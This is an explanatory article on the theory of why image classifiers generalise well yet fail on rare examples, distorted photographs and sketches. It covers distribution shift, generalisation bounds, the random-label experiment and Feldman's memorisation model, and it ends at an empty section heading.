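# Why image classifiers fail on rare, distorted and sketched images, and what theory leaves unexplained

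## What generalisation means and which images are hard

Image classification means giving a picture a label, such as "dog" or "teapot". Since the early 2010s, the most accurate image classifiers have been neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. Generalisation is the extent to which a network's accuracy carries over to pictures outside its training set. A network can generalise well to new, ordinary photographs and still mislabel a bird photographed from below, a photograph with heavy noise, or a pencil sketch. Researchers disagree about how far these failures share a cause.

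### Training error, test error and expected error

Training starts from a collection of images with known labels. The network takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. A loss function turns the scores and the correct label into a single number, the loss, which is small when the correct class scores high. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many passes over the collection produce a trained classifier, f.

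Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The training error is the share of the n training images that f gets wrong:

training error = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A low training error is weak evidence about new images, since a sufficiently flexible function can fit every training label without capturing any pattern that holds beyond them. The quantity of interest is the expected error. Suppose that images and labels come from a probability distribution P(x, y), which fixes how often each kind of picture turns up with each label. The expected error is the probability that f mislabels a fresh draw:

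R(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from P

The textbook chapter *Generalization* in Dive into Deep Learning explains that nobody can compute R(f) exactly, because nobody knows P in full or can draw unlimited samples from it. Practitioners therefore keep some labelled images out of training and calculate the share that the classifier gets wrong, called the test error. Because the classifier is fixed before testing, each test image is an independent trial, and the test error equals R(f) on average. This requires the test images to come from the distribution of interest, according to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*. The training error need not equal R(f) on average, because the weights depend on the training images. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on seen and unseen examples.

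If R is a classifier's expected error, an estimate of R from m test images has a typical sampling error of √(R(1−R)/m). With an expected error of 6% and 10,000 test images, that is about a quarter of a percentage point. The estimate becomes less trustworthy when researchers try many models on one test set and keep the best ones. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists this among the criticisms of benchmark testing, since researchers may over time build models that exploit accidents of the test data.

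Images from the same distribution P as the training images are in-distribution. Images from a different distribution Q are out-of-distribution, and the difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. A small test error under P guarantees nothing about the error under Q without assumptions about how P and Q are related. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No classifier could handle this shift, because it cannot be detected from the images.

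### The networks and the image collections

Most image classifiers follow one of two designs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, then applies further filters to the results, so early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, and each layer updates the numerical description of every patch using all the others.

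CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a training method and a family of models trained with it. The method trains an image network and a text network together, so that they give similar lists of numbers to a picture and its caption, and dissimilar lists to a picture and a caption that don't match. To classify a picture, a user writes each candidate class name as a short caption and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The user can therefore change the list of classes after training.

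ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people sorted into categories. Its most used version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. LAION is a series of public collections of images and captions from the web, starting at about 400 million pairs and growing to billions. Web-scale models are those trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more.

### Four kinds of hard image

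Take a network whose training set holds only clean photographs, birds among them. Four different inputs could give it trouble.

| Input | Example | Distribution of images | Set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare example | A bird photographed from directly below | Same | Same |
| Distorted image | A bird photograph with heavy noise | Changed | Same |
| Rendition | A pencil sketch of a bird | Changed | Same |
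| Absent concept | An animal that belongs to none of the training classes | Changed | Changed |

Rare examples involve no distribution shift. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Bird images, for instance, include many species, shown in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a "long tail". All of them belong to P, but a finite training set may miss some, so a test image drawn from P can come from a subpopulation with no training images. If a subpopulation supplies one image in every n, the chance that a training set of n images contains none of it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n.

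Distorted images and renditions are both cases of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the correct label for any given input, P(y | x), does not. A noisy photograph of a bird, for example, should still be labelled "bird". *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that the optimal classifier stays the same under covariate shift, and attributes failures to training, which minimises the average error over inputs that no longer match those at test time. A single function could therefore handle both photographs and sketches, and a classifier fails on sketches because training arrived at a different one.

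Distorted images and sketches differ in how they are made. A program can add noise or blur to any photograph at any strength, so an experimenter can compare the same picture with and without it. No fixed operation turns a photograph into a drawing. The artist leaves out colour, surface texture and background, and may alter the object's proportions. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes on *distribution shift* use the term domain shift for a change from one type of image to another, such as from photographs to clipart or paintings. They use subpopulation shift for cases where the same types remain but their shares change.

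One standard correction for covariate shift weights each training image by the ratio of its kind's frequency at test time to its frequency in training. If birds photographed from below make up 2% of the training images and 20% of the test images, each of those training images gets a weight of ten. The method fails for sketches if the training set has none, because the ratio's denominator is zero and there are no sketches to weight.

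A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot name an object whose class is absent from the list, so the best it can do is decline to answer. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) treats this as a separate skill, "unknown class rejection". An ideal classifier would reject an unknown object even in a picture that closely resembles the training images, and would recognise a known object however odd it looked. CLIP lets a user supply the missing class name at test time, so whether a concept is absent for CLIP depends on whether its training images and captions included it.

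Terminology in this area is unsettled. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for new classes, while other papers also use it for changes in how common the known classes are or in what a label means. A rare concept is a whole category with few training examples. It differs from an absent concept and from a rare example within a common category. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) counts one case of rare concepts as a shift in the label distribution, where the training and test sets have the same labels and only their frequencies differ. The training classes follow a long tail, while the test set gives every class roughly equal weight.

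### Out-of-distribution relative to what

The table above assumes a training set of clean photographs. If a few thousand sketches were added to that set, the table's third row would no longer apply, even though the test images were the same. "Out-of-distribution" describes a relation between an image and a training set, so any claim that a test is out-of-distribution needs to name the training set. This matters most for web-scale models, because their training data already contains many of the distortions used in older tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that noise, blur and similar distortions were once a fair test for networks trained on ImageNet but are common in web data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

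Many current models are also trained on more than one dataset. A developer may first train a network on web images and then continue training it on ImageNet, a step called fine-tuning. A cartoon could resemble images from the first stage but not the second. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines an input as out-of-distribution for a given stage if it is improbable under that stage's data. This definition is sensible but often hard to apply, because companies frequently keep their pretraining data private.

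Deciding which images count as different from the training set takes some judgement, even when the whole set is available. Spratling even calls the boundary arbitrary, because every image outside the training set differs from it in some way. He adds that an image's distance from the training images is a poor guide to how hard it is to classify. Two photographs of one object from different angles may have little in common pixel by pixel and still be easy to match. An adversarial image, which an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, can be almost identical to a photograph like those in the training set and yet receive the wrong label.

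### How a good average can go with a bad failure

Suppose the images divide into subpopulations, the i-th of which makes up a share αᵢ of the total and has error Rᵢ. The total error is the weighted sum:

R(f) = Σ αᵢ Rᵢ(f)

Suppose 98% of the images are ordinary and 2% are unusual, and a classifier errs on 5% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the unusual ones. Its overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.049 + 0.012 = 0.061, or 6.1%. A reader who saw only that figure would think the classifier was good, without knowing that it fails on most of the unusual images.

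By the same arithmetic, cutting the rare group's error from 60% to 5% would lower the total error by 1.1 percentage points, while cutting the common group's error from 5% to 4% would lower it by 0.98. Someone optimising the average therefore has little more reason to fix the rare group than to make a small improvement on the common one. If the proportions changed so that half of all images came from the rare group, the same classifier's total error would be 32.5%.

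Error can be measured separately for each group only if the groups are known. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in medicine, where a single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different and nobody has recorded which type each one is. They add that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the small group may be the one that matters most. Feldman's subpopulations are even harder to list, since they need not correspond to any category a person would recognise. Sample size is also a problem, because a test set of 500 images would hold about ten from the 2% group, too few to measure its error more precisely than to within about 15 percentage points either way.

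A high error rate on a small group of images does not show why the classifier fails on them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes two possible causes. The group may be inherently hard because its members look too much like another class for any classifier to do well on them, or it may be so small that its errors have little effect on the average error that training minimises. The paper illustrates the second cause with a mathematical example using linear classifiers, which are much simpler than deep networks. As the rare group's share α shrinks towards zero, ordinary training can leave accuracy on the worst group at best roughly proportional to α, while a method that minimises the worst group's error brings that accuracy to within a margin of 100% that is also roughly proportional to α.

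### What an explanation should do

A network's weights and arithmetic determine its output on any image, so in one sense they already give a complete account of every failure. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) use this point to show that exactness alone is a poor standard, since such an account yields no general principle that anyone could use. They also show how easy it is to fit a theory to results after the fact, using a mock theory in which the number of primes among a network's rounded weights tracks its test performance. They study laboratory curiosities rather than image failures, but they conclude that a theory must predict beyond the data that suggested it, and that requirement applies just as well here.

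A useful explanation of failures on hard images should predict which images a classifier will get wrong, how large its error will be, and which change in training would help. The third prediction is the most useful for distinguishing between rival explanations. If the unusual 2% fail because training included too few of them, adding more should bring their error down from 60%, and we should be able to estimate how many are needed. If they fail because they look like another class, the error should level off however many are added. "The network fails on sketches because sketches are out-of-distribution" is a poor explanation by this standard, because it doesn't predict how large the error will be or whether fixing it would take ten training drawings or ten million.

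Theorists of deep learning have recently set similar goals. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory that makes quantitative predictions and helps people design datasets. They also observe that current work mostly focuses on coarse aggregate statistics. This is a limitation for understanding the failures described here, because a theory could predict the 6.1% exactly without indicating which images make it up.

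## Networks that fit random labels: what theory says about ordinary test error

Theorists still disagree about why modern image networks classify new photographs well, and it helps to consider that question before asking why the networks fail on sketches. The long-standing answer from statistical learning theory is that if a classifier comes from a limited set of functions and still fits many training examples, it will probably do well on new examples from the same distribution. A simple experiment in 2016 showed that this answer, in its usual form, does not cover modern image networks.

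### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on the same images with either the true labels or labels picked at random. Each image kept its random label throughout training. Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network that fits them has learned nothing it could use to classify a new image.

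Most of the runs used CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks were small versions of two convolutional designs, Inception and AlexNet, and some multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The team also trained a full-size Inception network on ImageNet. These are the results without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting:

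| Network and dataset | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR10 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR10 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |
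| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On test images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Yet they fitted their training sets almost as well as the networks trained on true labels did. Training took only a small constant factor longer and required no change to the training settings. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels, and began to fit them sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because random images differ from one another more than photographs of the same class do.

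They also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. So a network can learn the real pattern from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. On Feldman's long-tail account, fitting every label, even by memorising, can help a network classify rare examples.

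Regularisation, the general name for safeguards against overfitting, does not explain the difference. Three common forms are weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and data augmentation, which adds cropped or recoloured copies of the images. Without them, Inception reached 59.80% test accuracy on ImageNet, far above chance for 1,000 classes. With all three, it reached 77.84%. With dropout and weight decay switched on, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10.

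Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n images of d numbers each. They cropped the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, so about 102,000 weights would be enough. Their small Inception network had about 1.65 million.

The 2020 paper *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* trained networks on randomly labelled CIFAR10 images, then trained them further on fresh images. The earlier training sometimes helped, because the networks had learned properties of the images themselves despite the random labels, and sometimes hurt, because their later layers had become too specialised.

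### Why the classical bound becomes empty

Uniform convergence is the classical way to reason from training error to expected error. Let H be the set of all functions a network can compute as its weights vary. Uniform convergence holds if, with high probability, the training error is close to the expected error for every function in H at once. The two errors are then close for whichever function training produces.

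How close the two errors lie depends on how flexible H is. For two classes with labels +1 and −1, Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility as the ability to match coin flips:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here σ₁, …, σₙ are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and E is the average over all sequences of flips. By a standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every h in H satisfies

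R(h) ≤ training error of h + Rad(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 where h matches the coin flip and −1 where it doesn't, so the products average 0 if h matches half the flips and 1 if it matches them all. A sequence of coin flips is a set of random labels. If a network can fit nearly any random labels on its training images, the maximum average is close to 1 for nearly every sequence, so Rad(H) is also close to 1.

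For a network with zero training error, the bound then becomes R(h) ≤ 0 + 1 + a small positive number. No error rate can exceed 1, so the inequality is true of every classifier. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. More data of the same order would not help, because the last term is only about 0.02 with 50,000 images and δ = 5%. Rad(H) alone makes the bound vacuous. Zhang and colleagues worked with ten or more classes, but they expect the same result for related two-class problems.

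Better constants would not make the bound useful either. Rad(H) depends on the images and on H but not on the correct labels, so it is the same for the true-label and random-label runs. Any bound that depends only on the images and H has to hold for both networks, so on CIFAR10 it must be at least 90 percentage points, the gap of the network trained on random labels. Two other measures have the same weakness because they do not depend on the correct labels: the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that H can fit under every possible labelling, and uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result.

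*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the argument as a short deduction. If the network's effective set of functions were simple, the gap between training error and expected error would be small. Random labels force expected error to be high, so training error would also be high. But training error was near zero, so the set is not simple. The network still generalises well when trained on true labels.

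### Keeping only the functions that training finds

H contains every function the weights could express, but gradient descent reaches only some of them. An obvious repair is to discard the functions that training never finds on real data and apply uniform convergence to the rest. Many of the bounds published after 2016 take roughly this approach, often by replacing the number of weights with a measure of their size, such as how far they move from their random starting values.

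Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how these bounds change as the training set grows. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each run when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training images, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error fell to about 37% of its former value and the bounds became nearly five times as large.

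The measures of weight size were the cause. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4. Another common ingredient of the bounds, a product measuring how much the layers can stretch their inputs, grew in proportion to m. These results came from updating the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a milder explanation, that a network's scores are distorted only around its training images, and finds no strong evidence for it.

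Nagarajan and Kolter then proved a stronger result using examples, including a linear classifier and a wide neural network, in which gradient descent reliably finds a function with expected error below some small ε. Even when they considered only the functions with this low error that gradient descent produces, two-sided uniform convergence gave a bound no better than 1 − ε.

The gap can be this large even when every function in the set is good, because uniform convergence compares each function with training sets other than its own. A function with expected error below ε can have a gap of 1 − ε only if it gets nearly all of some training set wrong. In these examples such training sets exist, and the theorem cannot exclude them as improbable. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the learned boundaries as simple overall but with "microscopic complexities". A new example rarely falls in one of the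 small regions where a function makes errors, but an otherwise typical training set can consist almost entirely of examples that do.

The proof covers constructed examples in which models are trained without explicit regularisation. It shows that uniform convergence can fail completely even when a model generalises very well, so the method cannot explain every case of good generalisation. The proof does not show that the method must fail for a particular network trained on ImageNet.

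### Bounds that favour simple functions

Another family of bounds treats the functions in H unequally. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each function h a prior probability P(h). Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, starts from the simplest version, which applies when the functions can be listed one by one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

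R(h) ≤ training error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

H may be as large as one likes. The price depends only on the function that training actually finds, and it is low if the prior gave that function a high probability. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single function to a probability distribution Q over functions, which may depend on the data. A common form is

average R under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

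The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q departs from P. It is small if the functions that are likely under Q are also likely under the prior P.

A useful prior gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly C ln 2. One can then compute the bound by training a network, measuring its training error, compressing it and putting the file size into the formula. With 50,000 images, δ = 5% and zero training error, storing the small Inception network's 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each gives a bound on test error of about 1,900%. A file of 4,000 bits (half a kilobyte) would give about 17%.

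Lotfi and colleagues came close to this in 2022. Wilson reports that they showed, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10. Their bound differs in detail from the simple one above, but the simple calculation shows how much a network must be compressed to reach such a figure.

The same formula shows why these bounds can distinguish true labels from random ones. A function that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to contain the information in those labels, about 166,000 bits. The bound is then 107%, and it is the same however many images there are, because each one adds another random label to store. According to Wilson, Dziugaite and Roy found the same contrast on MNIST in 2017, where their PAC-Bayes bounds were informative for real data and vacuous for noisy data.

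Nagarajan and Kolter had objected that the numerically useful bounds apply only to compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks, and that extending them to the original network is hard. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous in their constructed examples. Wilson answers that current versions cover networks with fixed weights and can become tighter as networks grow. A method can fail on some constructed problems and still give a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR10. But that bound applies to a network that has already been trained and compressed, and it shows that the network is simple without explaining why training produced a simple one.

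Even a loose bound would be useful if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared over 40 complexity measures with the gaps between training and test error. Several measures of weight size tended to be higher when the gap was smaller, the opposite of what a useful measure should show. Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the training loss rises when the weights shift slightly, predicted the gap better. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averaging over many settings can hide failures. Checking each kind of change separately, they found that every measure they tested failed under some change. Wilson himself warns against relying on sharpness alone,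 since it depends on how one writes down the weights, and one can easily construct flat solutions that generalise badly.

### Whether an explanation already exists

Wilson thinks theorists had the tools to understand the random-label experiment all along. His central idea is the soft inductive bias. A learning method can allow complicated functions, as long as it prefers simple ones among those that fit the data equally well.

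He illustrates this with a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, that runs up to the 150th power. The training loss adds a penalty that grows with the power:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

If the data lie on a line, the simplest good fit is a line, and the polynomial's higher terms stay close to zero. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher terms to fit the noise exactly. Like the neural networks, it can fit noise and still generalise when the data have a pattern. Wilson also repeats the partly randomised CIFAR10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older method that is not a neural network. The Gaussian process also fits every altered label, and its test accuracy declines gradually as the share of altered labels rises.

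These examples show that the ability to fit noise and still generalise is not peculiar to deep networks and does not contradict every existing theory. They do less to explain why neural networks prefer simple functions, since nobody adds a penalty like the polynomial's to an image classifier. Wilson suggests that simple solutions occupy a larger share of the space of possible weights as a network grows, so training is more likely to find them. In support, he cites work by Chiang and colleagues, who picked weights at random until they found a set with low training loss and got generalisation competitive with ordinary training. He calls the reasons larger networks favour simplicity "a fascinating open question".

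The right measure of simplicity is also unsettled. Zhang and colleagues considered the size of the weights. In a linear model, gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, and a method of this kind reached 1.2% test error on MNIST with no regularisation. Preprocessing the images with a set of standard filters halved the error but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390, so the more accurate classifier was more complicated by this measure.

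Simon and colleagues cite Wilson and agree with him that an implicit preference for simple functions captures an important principle, but they see it as the beginning of an explanation. Theory must still explain how the architecture, the training procedure and the structure of natural images together produce that preference. They expect the answer to come from "learning mechanics", their name for a theory that would follow training as it happens and predict average behaviour accurately instead of proving worst-case limits.

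Theorists can already predict test error for simplified networks. In one limit of very wide networks, the weights barely move during training, and the network behaves like a classical method called kernel regression. Theorists can then calculate its expected test error from the architecture and the structure of the data, and the calculation matches experiments. But a network in this limit doesn't learn new internal features of its images, and the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

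Simon and colleagues list ten open directions:

- solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning
- the structure of natural data
- whether training minimises some form of complexity
- a formal definition of features
- whether finite networks approximate infinite ones
- the removal of hyperparameters, the settings that a developer has to choose
- the prediction of scaling exponents, the rates at which loss falls as models and datasets grow
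- the role of loss curvature
- what makes a good optimiser
- why different models learn similar representations

None of the ten problems is directly about distribution shift. A theory of natural data could eventually help explain it, because such a theory would have to describe what photographs have in common and perhaps what they share with drawings. But solving all ten could still leave the failures on sketches unexplained. Many researchers doubt that even the listed problems will be solved. *Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about the paper, describes widespread pessimism about deep learning theory among academics and the people who build AI systems.

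In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) track how training changes a network's outputs, using a table called the tangent kernel. Each entry measures how much a training step on one output changes another. Adding up the kernel's effects over a whole training run separates two kinds of direction in which the training outputs could change. Training reduced the loss along directions in the "signal channel" but not along those in the "reservoir", and Litman and Guo prove that error left in the reservoir has no effect on predictions for any test image. They argue that within the signal channel, genuine patterns build up steadily while the random fluctuations of training largely cancel.

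The theory needs several assumptions. The outputs must vary smoothly with the weights, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink at zero. The loss must be a convex function of the outputs. The exact relation between changes in training outputs and changes in test outputs requires squared loss, but most classifiers are trained with a different loss. The argument that noise cancels also needs a stability condition, roughly that swapping a couple of training examples barely changes the relevant gradients. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the predicted changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 0.165.

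The reservoir result holds for any test images, including sketches. It rules out one possible source of error on them but gives no reason to expect the remaining error to be small. Litman and Guo's estimate of expected error applies to fewer cases because it assumes that training and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a training example with a test example would leave the probabilities unchanged. This assumption fails when the training images are photographs and the test images are sketches.

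### What a bound on the average allows

The bounds above all concern R(f), the error averaged over the training distribution. Suppose a theorem guarantees that this average is at most R. Let a subpopulation make up a share p of the images and have error Rₚ. Its contribution to the total is p × Rₚ, and the other images cannot contribute a negative amount, so

p × Rₚ ≤ R, and therefore Rₚ ≤ R/p

With R = 5% and p = 2%, the limit on the subpopulation's error is 250%, which rules nothing out because error cannot exceed 100%. The classifier could mislabel every image in the subpopulation, adding two percentage points to its overall error, and still mislabel about 3% of all other images without exceeding R. The 16.6% bound for CIFAR10 would likewise allow a classifier to mislabel every image in one of the ten classes.

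Bounds on average error would have to be much tighter to help with small subpopulations. To guarantee an error of at most 50% on a subpopulation that makes up 2% of the data, the bound on average error has to reach 1%. In the description-length formula with zero training error, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images. Lowering it from 16.6% to 1% would take about 275 times as many images, or nearly 14 million, if the compressed network stayed the same size.

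If the subpopulation is known in advance, a theorist can apply the formula to its images alone. That leaves only 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, which multiplies the bound by about seven, from 16.6% to 117%. Sketches have zero weight in a distribution of photographs, so even R = 0 would not limit the error on them.

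## Rare examples inside a class: the memorisation model and its tests

Each rare subpopulation has little effect on average error, but a class may contain thousands of them, which together can account for much of it. Feldman used this to explain why the most accurate networks fit nearly every training label, including those of strange and mislabelled images. He argued that on long-tailed data, a learner must memorise such labels to get close to the lowest achievable error.

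### Training images that are the only one of their kind

Feldman's simplest model treats each subpopulation as a single point with one correct label. The learner doesn't know how common each of the N points is, only a list of possible frequencies, called the prior. Each point gets a frequency picked at random from this list, and the frequencies are then divided by their total so that they add up to 1. The labels are drawn separately, from a distribution that represents what the learner knows about them in advance. The training set consists of n labelled points, drawn independently according to these frequencies.

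An example that appears exactly once in a training set of n examples is called a singleton. If the learner can't infer a singleton's label from the other examples, it can fit that example only by memorising it. A point with frequency near 1/n has a reasonable chance of appearing again in a test set of similar size, so memorising its label lowers the expected error by about 1/n. Feldman calls such points atypical. A far rarer point, which he calls an outlier, will probably never appear again, so memorising it gains almost nothing.

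The learner can't tell an atypical singleton from an outlier, since it has seen each of them once. In one of Feldman's examples, half of all images come from n/2 points that each have frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 points that each have frequency 1/n², where n is the number of training images. With 50,000 training images, we should expect about 9,200 atypical singletons and 25,000 outliers. The atypical singletons account for 18% of all future images, and the outliers for 0.001%. A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore the outliers, but one that doesn't know them has to memorise all 34,200 labels or do badly on the 18%.

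Following classical generalisation bounds would lead to the wrong choice here. A bound that doesn't use the prior must hold even if every singleton is an outlier. As Feldman points out, someone who used Rademacher complexity to decide how many labels to memorise would therefore fit none of the singletons.

### The cost of an unfitted example

Feldman's theorem gives a price for each singleton that the learner gets wrong:

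expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of mislabelled singletons

The errors are averages over the random frequencies, labels and training sets. The price τ₁ depends only on the distribution of frequencies and on n:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a point, and E is the average over its possible frequencies. A point with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives the expected frequency of a point that has appeared once. The factor n cancels, leaving the formula for τ₁.

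The model draws frequencies and labels independently, so the labels give no information about which points are common, and each mistake on a singleton adds τ₁ to the error on average. For points missing from the training set, the best strategy is to guess the most likely label. A learner can do that whether or not it fits the singletons, so it can't make up for mistakes on singletons elsewhere. The full theorem has similar terms for points that appear twice, three times and so on.

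Feldman applies the model to 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations with a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The most common subpopulation supplies about 4,400 examples, the 4,400th supplies about one, and the rarest has roughly a 9% chance of supplying any. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation. Each singleton the classifier fails to fit raises its expected error by τ₁, which is about 0.47/n.

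The 8,500 or so singletons therefore represent subpopulations that together make up about 0.17 × 0.47 = 8% of all images. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the learner guesses at random on any singleton it hasn't memorised. Nine guesses in ten are wrong, so not memorising adds about 7 percentage points of error. Even the best learner has an error of about 15% in this example, because it has to guess on another 17% of images, which come from subpopulations with no training examples. With two classes, half the guesses are right, so the avoidable error falls to 4 points and the best learner's error to 8.5%.

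Memorisation does not always help on long-tailed data. Feldman also proves that if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the size of the training set, ignoring singletons can add negligible error even when there are many of them. In that case, the subpopulations common enough to affect accuracy have all appeared several times, and nearly all the singletons are outliers. The benefit of memorising therefore depends on the size of the training set as well as on the data distribution.

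The same account covers mislabelled examples. If the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any other label, the learner should fit it, although some labels fitted this way will be wrong. Not fitting such a label increases the expected error by τ₁ multiplied by the difference between the probability that the label is correct and the probability of the next most likely label. In a well-represented subpopulation, however, the other examples show the correct label, and memorising a wrong one can do harm.

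### From repeated points to photographs

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so memorising the label of one photograph helps only if it changes the network's predictions on others. Feldman extends the model by letting each subpopulation contain many different images with the same label. He assumes "coupling", meaning that the learner's prediction on a training image resembles its prediction on a random member of the same subpopulation. The strength of the coupling for singletons, λ₁, runs from 0 to 1, and the expected error added by an unfitted singleton becomes λ₁τ₁.

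He shows that coupling holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, if the subpopulations form tight, well-separated clusters. He also proves it for certain linear classifiers when the images have very many dimensions and the subpopulations have little in common. For deep networks he argues only by analogy, on the grounds that their last layers behave somewhat like both methods.

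To test the theory on a network, one needs a way to identify memorised labels. Feldman defines the memorisation score of training example i, for a training algorithm A and a training set S, as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct on xᵢ after training on S] − Pr[correct on xᵢ after training on S without example i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. An ordinary photograph of a bee scores near 0, because a network trained on the other bee photographs would still label it correctly. A photograph that the network labels correctly only if it was in the training set scores near 1. The average score equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from the tiny effect of training on one example fewer. A network that fits every training label and labels 76% of new images correctly therefore has an average memorisation score of about 0.24.

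The theory predicts that any method that limits memorisation will reduce accuracy, most of all on rare groups. Differential privacy is one such method, because it restricts how much any single example can affect the trained model. Feldman cites results in which training the same networks with differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This is weak evidence by itself, because private training also adds noise, which could hurt accuracy on common images too.

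Feldman's model predicts that limiting memorisation lowers accuracy more for rarer groups. In one of his calculations, two groups each contain 5,000 subpopulations, but one supplies 50,000 training images and the other 10,000. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller one. Other researchers have observed the same pattern in experiments with private training and with compressed networks.

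### Retraining networks to find memorised images

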